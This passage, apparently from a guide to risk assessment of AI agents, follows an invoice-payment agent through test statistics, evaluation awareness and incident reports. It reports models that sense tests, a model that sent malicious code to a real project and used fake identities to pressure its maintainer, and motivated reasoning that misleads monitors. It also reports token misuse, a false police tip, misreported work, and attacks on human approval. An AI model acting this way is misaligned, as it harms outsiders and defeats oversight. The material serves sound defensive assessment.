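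*ReliabilityBench* (2026), which tests agents under the kinds of stress they meet in real use, also warns that the independence assumption often fails. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of 23,392 runs, reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. The invoice team would probably overestimate its agent's reliability if it tested one invoice at a time but then had the agent work through a whole morning's mail in one session.

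Developers' reports can be hard to convert into a bound on the failure rate. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results at or near zero published by AI companies. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google's counted a challenge as solved if at least one of between five and 30 attempts succeeded. None of these totals counts independent runs. A bare "0%" is even less useful, because it could mean four failures in 1,000 runs, rounded down, or no failures in 20 runs, which leaves room for a true rate of 14%. A company that rents a model should ask its supplier for the number of failures and the number of different cases.

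The test cases also have to resemble real ones. If the team writes all the test emails, the emails will probably share the team's spelling, layout and ideas about what fraud looks like. Real invoices from the company's mailbox, with false details inserted, are better.

Testing on a random sample of emails doesn't account for criminals, who try variations until one works and then reuse it. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, a fraudster who tries 100 has a 63% chance of at least one success. The team can have its testers adapt in the same way and judge the agent by how long they take to succeed. The bound from 1,000 fixed emails still applies only to emails like those.

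Finally, changing the model makes some of the runs out of date. Those runs may still be a reasonable guide to the payment software, but the team needs a new count for anything that depends on the model's behaviour.

### Planted errors that left no trace

A clean result is worth little if the test couldn't have detected a failure. Boston and colleagues found this when they planted errors in the paperwork for an agent that helps with audits by looking for bills that a company left out of its accounts. They generated 120 bundles for fictional manufacturers, each with ten linked files such as invoices, purchase orders, shipping records and bank statements. Twenty bundles were error-free. Each of the other 100 had one planted error, which was a wrong total, unit price or quantity, a mismatch in the supplier's details, or dates in an impossible order. Some errors were obvious and others very subtle.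 The agent also processed error-free versions of those 100, making 220 runs in all.

The agent had two known defects of a kind Boston and colleagues consider typical of newly assembled systems. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents received nothing to compare, so it reported no problems in any bundle. The researchers wanted to know whether monitoring software could do better by analysing the agent's processing records, such as how many fields it extracted and how long each stage took.

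The monitors produced 10,453 findings, which the researchers sorted on an FMEA-style severity scale. The scale has four levels, from catastrophic to negligible, and a person must review any finding in the top two. No finding was rated catastrophic or negligible.

| Where the finding came from | Severity | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Checks within a single run | Marginal | 10,136 |
| Comparisons between runs | Marginal | 74 |
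| Comparisons between runs | Critical | 23 |
| Check for missing documents | Critical | 220 |

Sorting cut the number of findings that people had to investigate from 10,453 to 243, but 220 of those were false alarms, which leaves 23 critical findings. The simulator had counted hidden files that Mac computers create, so the monitor expected 20 documents in every bundle and found ten. Boston and colleagues explain this in a footnote but still describe the alarms in their discussion as a sign that the agent had dropped documents.

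The monitors raised the same pattern of alarms whether or not a bundle contained a planted error. The researchers had expected the results to vary more when there was one. They attribute this to a defect that affected every document in the same way and so hid anything specific to one document. A defect that appeared only sometimes, for example in long documents, might hide fewer errors.

The totals make the severity sorting look more impressive than it is. Each monitor had a preassigned severity level, and the researchers sorted on severity alone, leaving out their method's scores for probability and breadth of impact. A finding's level therefore depended on which monitor raised the alarm, regardless of the size of the error. The study also covers only one agent, one audit procedure and artificial documents. It is still good evidence that 100 known errors can pass through a monitored system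 undetected.

The invoice team can check that its test system detects failures by including a few payments it knows to be wrong. If the system doesn't count them as failures, the team has to repair it before treating a clean run as evidence. A failure reported in every run is also suspect, because the fault may be in the test.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often consider whether they are in a test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs when AISI examined it before release, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In earlier tests, two of Anthropic's models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but AISI said it could not rule out that they behaved differently because they knew about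 the evaluation.

A larger sample doesn't help if the model can tell a test from real work. The rule of three puts an upper bound on the failure rate only in situations like the test, so 30,000 clean runs would support a precise claim about the model's behaviour in tests, but not in real work.

Models may behave better when they think someone is watching. Anthropic's risk report for 2026 raises this possibility, among others, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would weaken any claim that it is safe because it lacks them.

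Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study that found the opposite of the first worry. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 24% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, seemingly because they guessed wrong about its purpose. Those that realised they should respect the warnings did so 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

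A model's suspicion that it is being tested can push results in either direction, and few developers publish how far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, awareness of a test influenced a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result. That seems a fair complaint, since a reader who knows only the 43% figure can't tell how to adjust a failure rate.

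The invoice company can make its tests harder to recognise. OpenAI warns that models notice inconsistent replies from simulated tools, even when the rest of the conversation is real. The error message in row C should therefore be one that the bank's software produces. The email containing the dummy password in row D should look as old as its date, or the model may treat the test as one about hidden instructions. The team can also insert test cases into the agent's live work, intercept the payments, and compare how often the model mentions a test there and in the laboratory. A large difference would be a reason to trust the laboratory figures less.

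A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects only the evidence about the model. The payment software compares account numbers the same way regardless of what the model believes, so the company can rely more heavily on tests of that check.

### A release that test results stopped

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September because of its own test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas (interview reprinted in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it was more inclined to go ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. For an invoice company, these regressions are similar to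 row C, a failed payment reported as made, and row D, the use of credentials nobody gave the agent.

The model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often when a task became difficult, a problem OpenAI calls laziness. Jain described a trade-off between reducing laziness and keeping the model within the limits of the task. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Journal's account doesn't include the scores or the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far short it fell or how many test runs the decision was based on.

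OpenAI had commercial reasons to release the model. It had expected to launch within days or weeks, and its annual developer conference was the next day. A test result that costs the tester money is more believable than one that helps sales. It is also usually easier to show that a failure can happen, which takes one run, than to show that it is rare. But the study of warnings suggests that even a bad result may exaggerate how badly a model would behave in real use.

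In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had held the model back. It added that OpenAI had introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, which slows its releases.

The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the OpenAI safety report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and showed more signs of recognising tests. If the invoice agent's supplier switched to the new model, the team would have to rerun the test for row C, because an agent that omits obstacles from its reports may also omit a rejected payment.

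## What deployed agents have shown

A test can provoke only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Records of agents in use can show a team whether the failures on its worksheet happen, how often they happen, and which failures nobody listed. The hospital study used incident reports this way and found that both teams had left out missed doses. For AI agents, comparable records come mostly from 2025 and 2026 and include a year of attacks on working systems, bug reports from software projects, and incidents in which agents affected people uninvolved in the task.

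### Microsoft's list after a year of attacks

Microsoft's April 2025 taxonomy was mostly a forecast. The company's red team then attacked agents that were already in use, and *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* announced a second version in June 2026.

The red team confirmed several predictions from the 2025 list. It succeeded with malicious instructions in outside content, false items planted in an agent's memory, and ways around human approval, all at what Microsoft calls high or very high frequency. It defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard.

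The second version adds seven categories. The examples in the last column apply them to the invoice agent.

| New category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Text in a plug-in or tool description changes what the agent does | An update to the invoice reader makes the agent trust a false account |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the job redirect the agent | A "new payment policy" arrives with an invoice |
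| Trust between agents | One agent claims permissions it lacks, and another accepts the claim | A purchasing agent reports an approval that no manager gave |
| Visual attacks | Screen content that looks harmless to a person misleads an agent | A scanned invoice contains text that a clerk can't see |
| Session contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps | One email affects how the agent treats the rest of the morning's mail |
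| Plug-in abuse | A connected tool interferes with the agent or its other tools | A calendar tool alters how the agent uses the payment system |
| Disclosure of internal details | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | A reply to a supplier mentions the €5,000 limit |

Some of these refine older entries. Goal hijacking, for example, is a form of attackers taking control of an agent, which the first version already covered. The clearest omission was attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen, which had no real precedent in the 2025 list. The list was also written before the Model Context Protocol, now the usual standard for connecting models to outside tools, was widely adopted. In 2025 alone, researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in software that uses it. Even a careful team could have missed both, because the technology spread after the list came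 out.

Microsoft also reports that the year's work falsified some predictions, but its announcement doesn't name them, so a team can't use them to lower the scores of some rows. The announcement also gives no counts. Even with counts, a red team's success rate would measure how well a safeguard resists skilled attackers, not how often criminals try. The invoice team can therefore use these findings to add causes and worsen detection scores, but it needs another source for occurrence scores.

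The finding about human approval matters for the invoice company because a clerk's approval is its main control on every payment above €5,000. The team should test the approval step like any other safeguard. Microsoft recommends generating each approval request from the action the software is about to take, not from the agent's description. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo, and monitoring how often the agent asks for approval.

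### Faults in the software around the model

Many failures involve no attacker. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied bugs that developers had reported and fixed in 40 open-source projects for building or running agents. They sampled 385 of the 13,602 bug reports and fixes they collected and sorted them by hand into 34 types of fault in four groups.

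| Group | Faults | Example from the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and reliability | 155 | A database deletion fails and the software hides the error |
| Reasoning and control | 86 | A wrong setting runs the whole sequence several times |
| Context and memory | 67 | The software mishandles the times at which it stored memories |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | The agent sends a tool a request with the wrong structure |

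These counts add up to 370, so 15 of the sampled faults are missing from the classification. The paper also gives a cause for 361 faults. The most common cause (28%) was that two components expected data in different formats, followed by changes to outside software after the developers had built on it (22%). Only 24 of the 352 faults with a recorded symptom (7%) showed up as odd behaviour by the agent, such as repeating steps or ignoring its role. Half of those 24 came from the way the software kept track of the agent's state.

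The study is most useful to the invoice worksheet for the causes it identifies. The team attributed double payments (row B) to copies of invoices attached to reminders. But in two of the projects, a software fault made an agent call the same tool more than once, which could pay a supplier twice even if there is only one copy of the invoice. Row C assumes that the payment system returns an unclear error message, but the software between that system and the agent might lose the message. The fault with stored times matters for the memory row, because an agent with two accounts on file for a supplier may have to work out which is newer.

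The percentages are a poor guide to occurrence scores. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents, and only 37 from finished applications. Shah and colleagues also removed user mistakes, such as a wrong set-up, and reports that nobody could reproduce. If the invoice agent misread an error message once in 2,000 invoices, the developers might never reproduce it, so the 7% for odd behaviour is probably too low for a working agent.

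The researchers then surveyed 145 developers, and 122 thought the classification broadly matched their experience. Others named gaps, including work that stalls because the software never asks a person for approval, and agents that keep making requests after finishing the task. One respondent wanted a separate category for output that has the right form but is wrong. The researchers' example is an agent that reports success although its work has failed a check, which is very close to row C.

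Some respondents also wanted better coverage of failures between cooperating agents. MAST, an earlier study by Cemri and colleagues, covers these failures and emphasises coordination problems. Shah and colleagues object that it does not link failures to the components where they arise, and a team needs that link to decide which part of the system to change. The invoice company has only one agent, so MAST would become relevant if it added another, such as one to place orders.

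### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 an agent in a British government test attacked a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had to find a protected piece of data in simulated computer networks. The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet for anything else, because this had not seemed necessary.

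In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the company's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in a single run. The other five models took no out-of-scope actions, but they had only 44 runs between them, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 7% even if all five behave alike.

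The nearest row on the invoice worksheet is D, in which the agent finds a password and uses it to get past a block. UK AISI's agents also faced an obstacle, because the task was hard and in some runs a mistake in the instructions suggested that no permitted solution existed. In other runs the agent had all the information it needed and still went beyond the task. The team's wording of row D mentions only credentials, so it would not have covered fake identities or malicious code. A better wording would be "gets past a block by means that nobody authorised", with passwords as one cause among several.

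The detection score for that row would have been poor, and a 9 seems fair. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through an anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. But nobody was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might not have set off the alarm. The maintainer who refused the code was outside the system, so the institute can't count them as a safeguard. By the same standard, the 7 that the invoice team originally gave row A looks generous, since only a supplier's complaint would have revealed the fraud.

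### What the replays add

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated why the model did it. They resumed the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, using simulated tools and no internet access. Before each replay, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every replay, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section that forbade the attack outright, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be as high as 28%.

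This weakens two safeguards that might look good on a worksheet. An instruction such as "never use other people's credentials" reduces the risk, but the team can't rely on it to prevent the failure. Asking the model whether an action would be wrong does not test whether it will take the action. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers phrased the question.

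Monitoring the model's reasoning may not work well either. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, for example because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which a human programmer using such an assistant would also have. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can mislead a monitor by making the action look acceptable. An invoice agent told to clear a backlog might similarly conclude that a blocked payment is a software error. The company should therefore score detection using checks of the agent's actions.

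### Real forms and a false police tip

Anthropic published a report in October 2026 on unintended actions its Claude models had taken on real websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most were cases of what the company calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

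Several cases resemble row D. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes two in which a model used access tokens, the digital keys that websites issue, to reach public data that normally costs money. One of these happened during an Anthropic researcher's ordinary work, not during a test. In a third case, a model encountered an error in a university's analysis tool and exploited a flaw in the server to finish its calculation.

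Other models submitted forms by mistake. An unreleased research model filled in a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted a form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The worksheet has no row for an agent that makes a payment it believes is a draft. Row C also involves misreading what other software has done, but there the agent reports a payment that never happened. The team should add a row for mistaken submissions. It should also make sure the agent can't reach the real payment system if the dummy one fails during a test.

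The false police tip is harder to classify. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the tip form as if from someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description nearby. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The agent broke none of the listed rules. A worksheet based on those rules would have missed the failure, but one that listed effects on outsiders might have had a row for "sends invented information to a real organisation". The invoice agent could make the same kind of error by telling a supplier that an unapproved payment is on its way.

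The police website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay unacceptable. This case deserves a 10 for detection because none of Anthropic's safeguards caught the tip in time to stop it. The spam filter limited the harm, but it belonged to the police and did not alert Anthropic.

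| Incident | Nearest invoice row | Who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code sent to a real project | D, with wider wording | The maintainer, and UK AISI's general monitoring | 9 |
| Tokens that gave access to paid data | D | Anthropic, in a later review | 10 |
| A real form in place of a practice copy | None, though C is similar | Anthropic, in a later review | 10 |
| The false police tip | None | The police spam filter, then Anthropic after 72 days | 10 |

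### Changing the worksheet

After each incident, including those at other companies, the team should look for the row that covers it. If there is none, the team adds one and asks why it missed the failure, since it may have missed others for the same reason. After the false tip, for example, the team might check every list of forbidden actions for omissions.

If the row exists, its scores may need to change in light of the record. Row D has a detection score of 4, which would be reasonable only if the company were likely to catch the agent before it used a password. The team's planned alarm goes off when anyone uses one dummy password, and it would miss every method in the October report. Raising the detection score to 7 increases row D's RPN from 80 to 140 and moves the row from Low to High in the Action Priority grid.

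Scoring occurrence requires counting opportunities for failure as well as failures. The team's guess for row D is about 0.8 times a year. If the log shows that the agent runs into a block ten times a month, or 120 times a year, the guess is right only if the agent breaks out in fewer than one in 150 of those cases. The team would need about 450 test runs without a breakout to support that. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, but on a very hard task with its filters off, so that figure would be far too high for invoices. The result still suggests that the team should count blocks as well as invoices.

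Records also miss failures that nobody noticed. Suppose that in six months and 60,000 invoices, the clerk catches 20 failed payments that the agent reported as made, or one in 3,000, which fits row C's occurrence score of 4. If the clerk found only a third of the false reports that the team slipped into the work as a test, the real number is probably about 60, or one in 1,000, and the score should rise to 5. Without this correction, a company whose checks catch fewer failures will get a better occurrence score.

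For each incident, the log should record when the failure happened, when somebody noticed it, who noticed, and whether that person was inside the company. It should also include near misses, such as a payment that the bank-details check held, because they show how often a cause occurs even when the safeguard works.

### When to reopen the assessment

UK AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admits in its report that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. This lapse had nothing to do with any one model's behaviour. A company can avoid the same lapse by deciding in advance which events will reopen its assessment, and who has to notice them.

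A new model version should be one of the events that trigger a retest. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Because the run was already going wrong at that point, these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary task would end in an attack. But they show how much can depend on the choice of model, so a supplier's assurance that the new version is safer is no reason to skip the retest. Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Anthropic models in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, perhaps partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

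Each function that a new tool adds to the analysis needs its own rows. The team should also recheck existing rows whose safeguards the tool could affect. If the agent gained a tool for updating supplier records, the bank-details check would no longer be independent of the agent. Changes to existing tools matter too, because Microsoft found that text in a tool's description can alter an agent's behaviour without any change to the code. Microsoft advises companies to keep outside tools at fixed versions and monitor their descriptions for changes. Shah and colleagues traced some faults to changes in outside software, which supports this advice.

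Wider permissions first make failures more severe. If the company raised the payment limit from €5,000 to €20,000, it could lose up to four times as much on a single unapproved payment, even if the agent made no more mistakes. Permissions that seem harmless need the same review. UK AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and one agent used it to contact strangers.

The team should also reopen the assessment after an incident that fits no row, or after a published incident that involves the same model or tool. A new kind of task may be another reason to reopen it, especially if the agent will often be unable to finish by permitted means. The team does not have to redo the whole worksheet each time, but it should write down which rows it reviewed and why it skipped the others.

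### What published records leave out

Nobody knows how many incidents go unnoticed. Hospital staff report only a small fraction of harmful events, and an agent's mistakes can be harder to see than harm to a patient. Companies have often looked for incidents only after an outside event prompted them to. After OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

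By September Anthropic knew of four such incidents and was looking for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Developers rarely publish the number of records behind such a result, but dividing 4 by 481 million would not give a useful failure rate. In most of the transcripts, the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. The search was also for serious cases, and the October report described lesser ones on real websites.

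For most agents, there is no total count of actions. A customer who hears of five bad payments by a popular invoice agent can't tell whether it made 10,000 payments or 100 million. The company's own log is better for this because it contains every invoice.

Companies also choose what to publish, beyond any incident reporting the law requires. Anthropic kept most of the affected organisations' names confidential at their request, which is understandable but prevents outsiders from asking those organisations for their own accounts. Such accounts are useful. The police statement, for example, gave the dates when Anthropic found and reported the tip. UK AISI and Anthropic have analysed the July attack and are sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group.

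Comparisons between suppliers are unreliable because each supplier chooses what to publish. A developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. An invoice company choosing between agents should therefore ask each supplier how many records it examined, how it chose them, and what share of planted failures its search found.

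Reported repairs call for similar questions. After the October findings, Anthropic tested its new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and they blocked all of them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations*. This check was necessary but limited, because the company already knew about those cases. The invoice team's check would be limited in the same way if it tested a new filter only on the forged email that had prompted it. Anthropic seems to recognise this limit, since it has kept live internet access restricted in its internal evaluations until it can establish that the safeguards are reliable. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) goes further and argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

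## Accident inquiries into assessments that were relied on

Companies choose what to publish about their own agents. Accident investigators can often learn more, because they obtain the documents behind a system as well as the record of what went wrong. Two aviation inquiries are useful for judging an assessment of an AI agent, because both involved a written assessment that people relied on and that turned out to be wrong.

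### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's summary of his 2009 inquiry, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, got into a bay containing a very hot air duct, and ignited.

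BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team finished it, and the technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The UK government's *MASSC*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, lists differences between the safety case and the real aircraft. The last column gives an equivalent error for the invoice agent.

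| Claim in the safety case | The real aircraft | Equivalent error |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither | Counting on the bank-details check for payments that never go through it |
| The hot duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it throughout flight, for extra air conditioning | Assuming the agent reads only invoices when clerks also forward it other emails |
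| Insulation covers the ducts | The insulation had gaps, and some ducts had none | Assuming every supplier has a bank account on record |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 | Guessing row C's rate when the clerks already keep a list of false reports |

If the leak rate was meant for the whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would have required 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying continuously. People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. The complete version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

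The worst error was probably the description of a fire suppression system that did not exist, because a reader who believed in it had little reason to think further about how a fire might start.

The fire may well have started without any part of the aircraft failing. The duct was hot because it was in use, and the valve that released the fuel was designed to release it. According to the UK government manual, this explanation is at least as likely as not, although an earlier military board of inquiry thought a leaking coupling equally probable. An FMEA limited to how each part could fail might therefore have missed the fire, which is Leveson's objection to the method. The danger came from three pieces of design work about ten years apart: the duct in about 1969, the extra air conditioning in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. An agent can acquire its mailbox, memory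 and payment tool in the same piecemeal way, but much faster.

The safety case listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many hazards, it recommended only further work. According to Haddon-Cave, the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left in this state at the handover meetings in 2004. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ signed them off without having read any. The ministry's team then dealt with the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". The list never included the possibility that fuel could overflow from the valve and run back into the bay, even though crews had already seen fuel escape that way.

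Haddon-Cave argues that writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise because everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. In fact, the fleet had already lost at least three aircraft to other causes. In November 2004 a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been taken as a warning. He still considers safety cases invaluable if operators help to write them, and he proposed calling them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

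A reviewer of the invoice agent could therefore ask who has seen each safeguard work in the system as the clerks now use it. A good answer includes a name and a date for every row. The reviewer should also ask how many rows are still open, and what the person who accepted each remaining risk had read beforehand. If that was a slide presentation, the reviewer should treat the row as open.

### The 737 MAX hazard rating

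Boeing rated the fatal hazard on the 737 MAX too low, as the ministry's team had done with the Nimrod. The aircraft's new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could activate it. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

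Boeing had carried out a functional hazard analysis, which considers what would happen if each function failed or acted when it should not. It rated an unintended movement of the tail by MCAS in normal flight as "Major", which is below "Hazardous" and "Catastrophic". Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted by AirInsight, found that this rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. According to AirlineRatings, the lower rating led Boeing not to test the full movement of the tail at low speed in a simulator or examine repeated mistaken activations of MCAS.

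Boeing also assumed that pilots would react within three seconds, as guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed. According to Malaysiakini, the crews took about eight seconds on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 and on a flight the evening before with the same problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) identified the same mismatch between the assumptions and how pilots actually responded. The reasoning seems to have been circular, because the belief that pilots would cope helped to justify the low rating, and the low rating meant Boeing did not have to run the simulator tests that might have shown otherwise.

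Boeing then raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Indonesian report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News (2019), found that this was much more than the original safety assessment specified. The new limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could reset and activate again, so an analysis of one activation would understate how far the tail could move in total. The FAA's review of the repaired aircraft (2021) lists this repeated activation and the reliance on one sensor as separate safety issues.

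According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, an international panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, and that the FAA had delegated too much of the work to Boeing. The hazard rating was one of several causes of the Lion Air crash. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and a component supplier.

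Raising a limit is one of the events that should reopen an assessment, so a reviewer can ask what limits the team assumed when it scored each row, and whether the agent still has them. The limits should cover how often the agent can act as well as the size of each action. The invoice team gave a double payment a severity of 4 because the supplier will usually return the money. If a software fault made the agent pay the same €5,000 invoice 20 times before anyone noticed, the company would be missing €95,000, possibly just before payday.

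Another useful question is which tests the team skipped because of a low score. Row D was rated Low in the Action Priority grid. If the team had therefore not tested whether the agent uses other people's passwords, nothing would have corrected the score.

The team should also time ordinary staff, because the engineer who built the alert will almost certainly be faster than they are. The Indonesian investigators wanted Boeing to design for regular airline pilots, not just highly skilled test pilots. The NTSB's recommendations cover the effect of several simultaneous alerts, which are also likely in an accounts office. If row C's detection score assumes that a clerk notices a false report the same day, the team should time the clerks who do the job on a busy afternoon, with other warnings on the screen.

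### Predicted failures in radiotherapy

Successful assessments are less well documented, because inquiries follow accidents. Radiotherapy may be the best place to look for examples, since staff plan a patient's treatment before they switch on the beam and can catch a mistake in the plan before it harms the patient.

*Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to generate an initial plan* (Rassiah, Su and colleagues, 2020) describes how physicists, therapists and the staff who calculate doses in a Utah department mapped the steps they follow to produce a treatment plan. They found 27 steps and 50 possible failures, and used a local database of errors to guide the occurrence scores. They then produced a checklist for the physicist who first reviews each plan. Assessments should lead to safeguards in this way, but the purpose of the study was to write the checklist. To show that it protects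 patients, the department would have to count the faulty plans that got past the reviewer before and after adopting it.

Two other studies examined the predictions themselves. At an English cancer centre, a team of seven predicted 36 failures in lung radiotherapy. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared these predictions with two years of local incident reports. The centre treats about 350 such patients a year, or about 700 over the two years. By the rule of three, a failure that never occurred in 700 treatments could still have a rate as high as 0.4%, or about three cases in the next 700. This assumes that staff report every failure.

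Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, put 23 predicted failures on the terminals where staff at a German hospital report incidents. They wanted to know whether the reports could validate the earlier analysis and provide real error rates to support the experts' occurrence scores. This arrangement removes the need to match reports to rows of the analysis years later, which the researchers in the antibiotics study had to do.

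None of the three studies was designed to count injuries prevented. They show that an assessment can lead to a safeguard and that a hospital can check its predictions against events. But they provide much weaker evidence that FMEA prevents harm than the two accident inquiries provide that an assessment can mislead.

The invoice company could measure the effect fairly cheaply. When the bank-details check holds a payment, a clerk can phone the supplier to ask whether the new account is genuine. Each false account is a loss of a known amount that the check prevented. A reviewer can then ask which rows of the assessment led the team to change something, and how many failures each change has caught since. If the check has caught none, either no criminal tried or the check doesn't work, and the team can find out which by sending it false payments.

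### What accidents can't show

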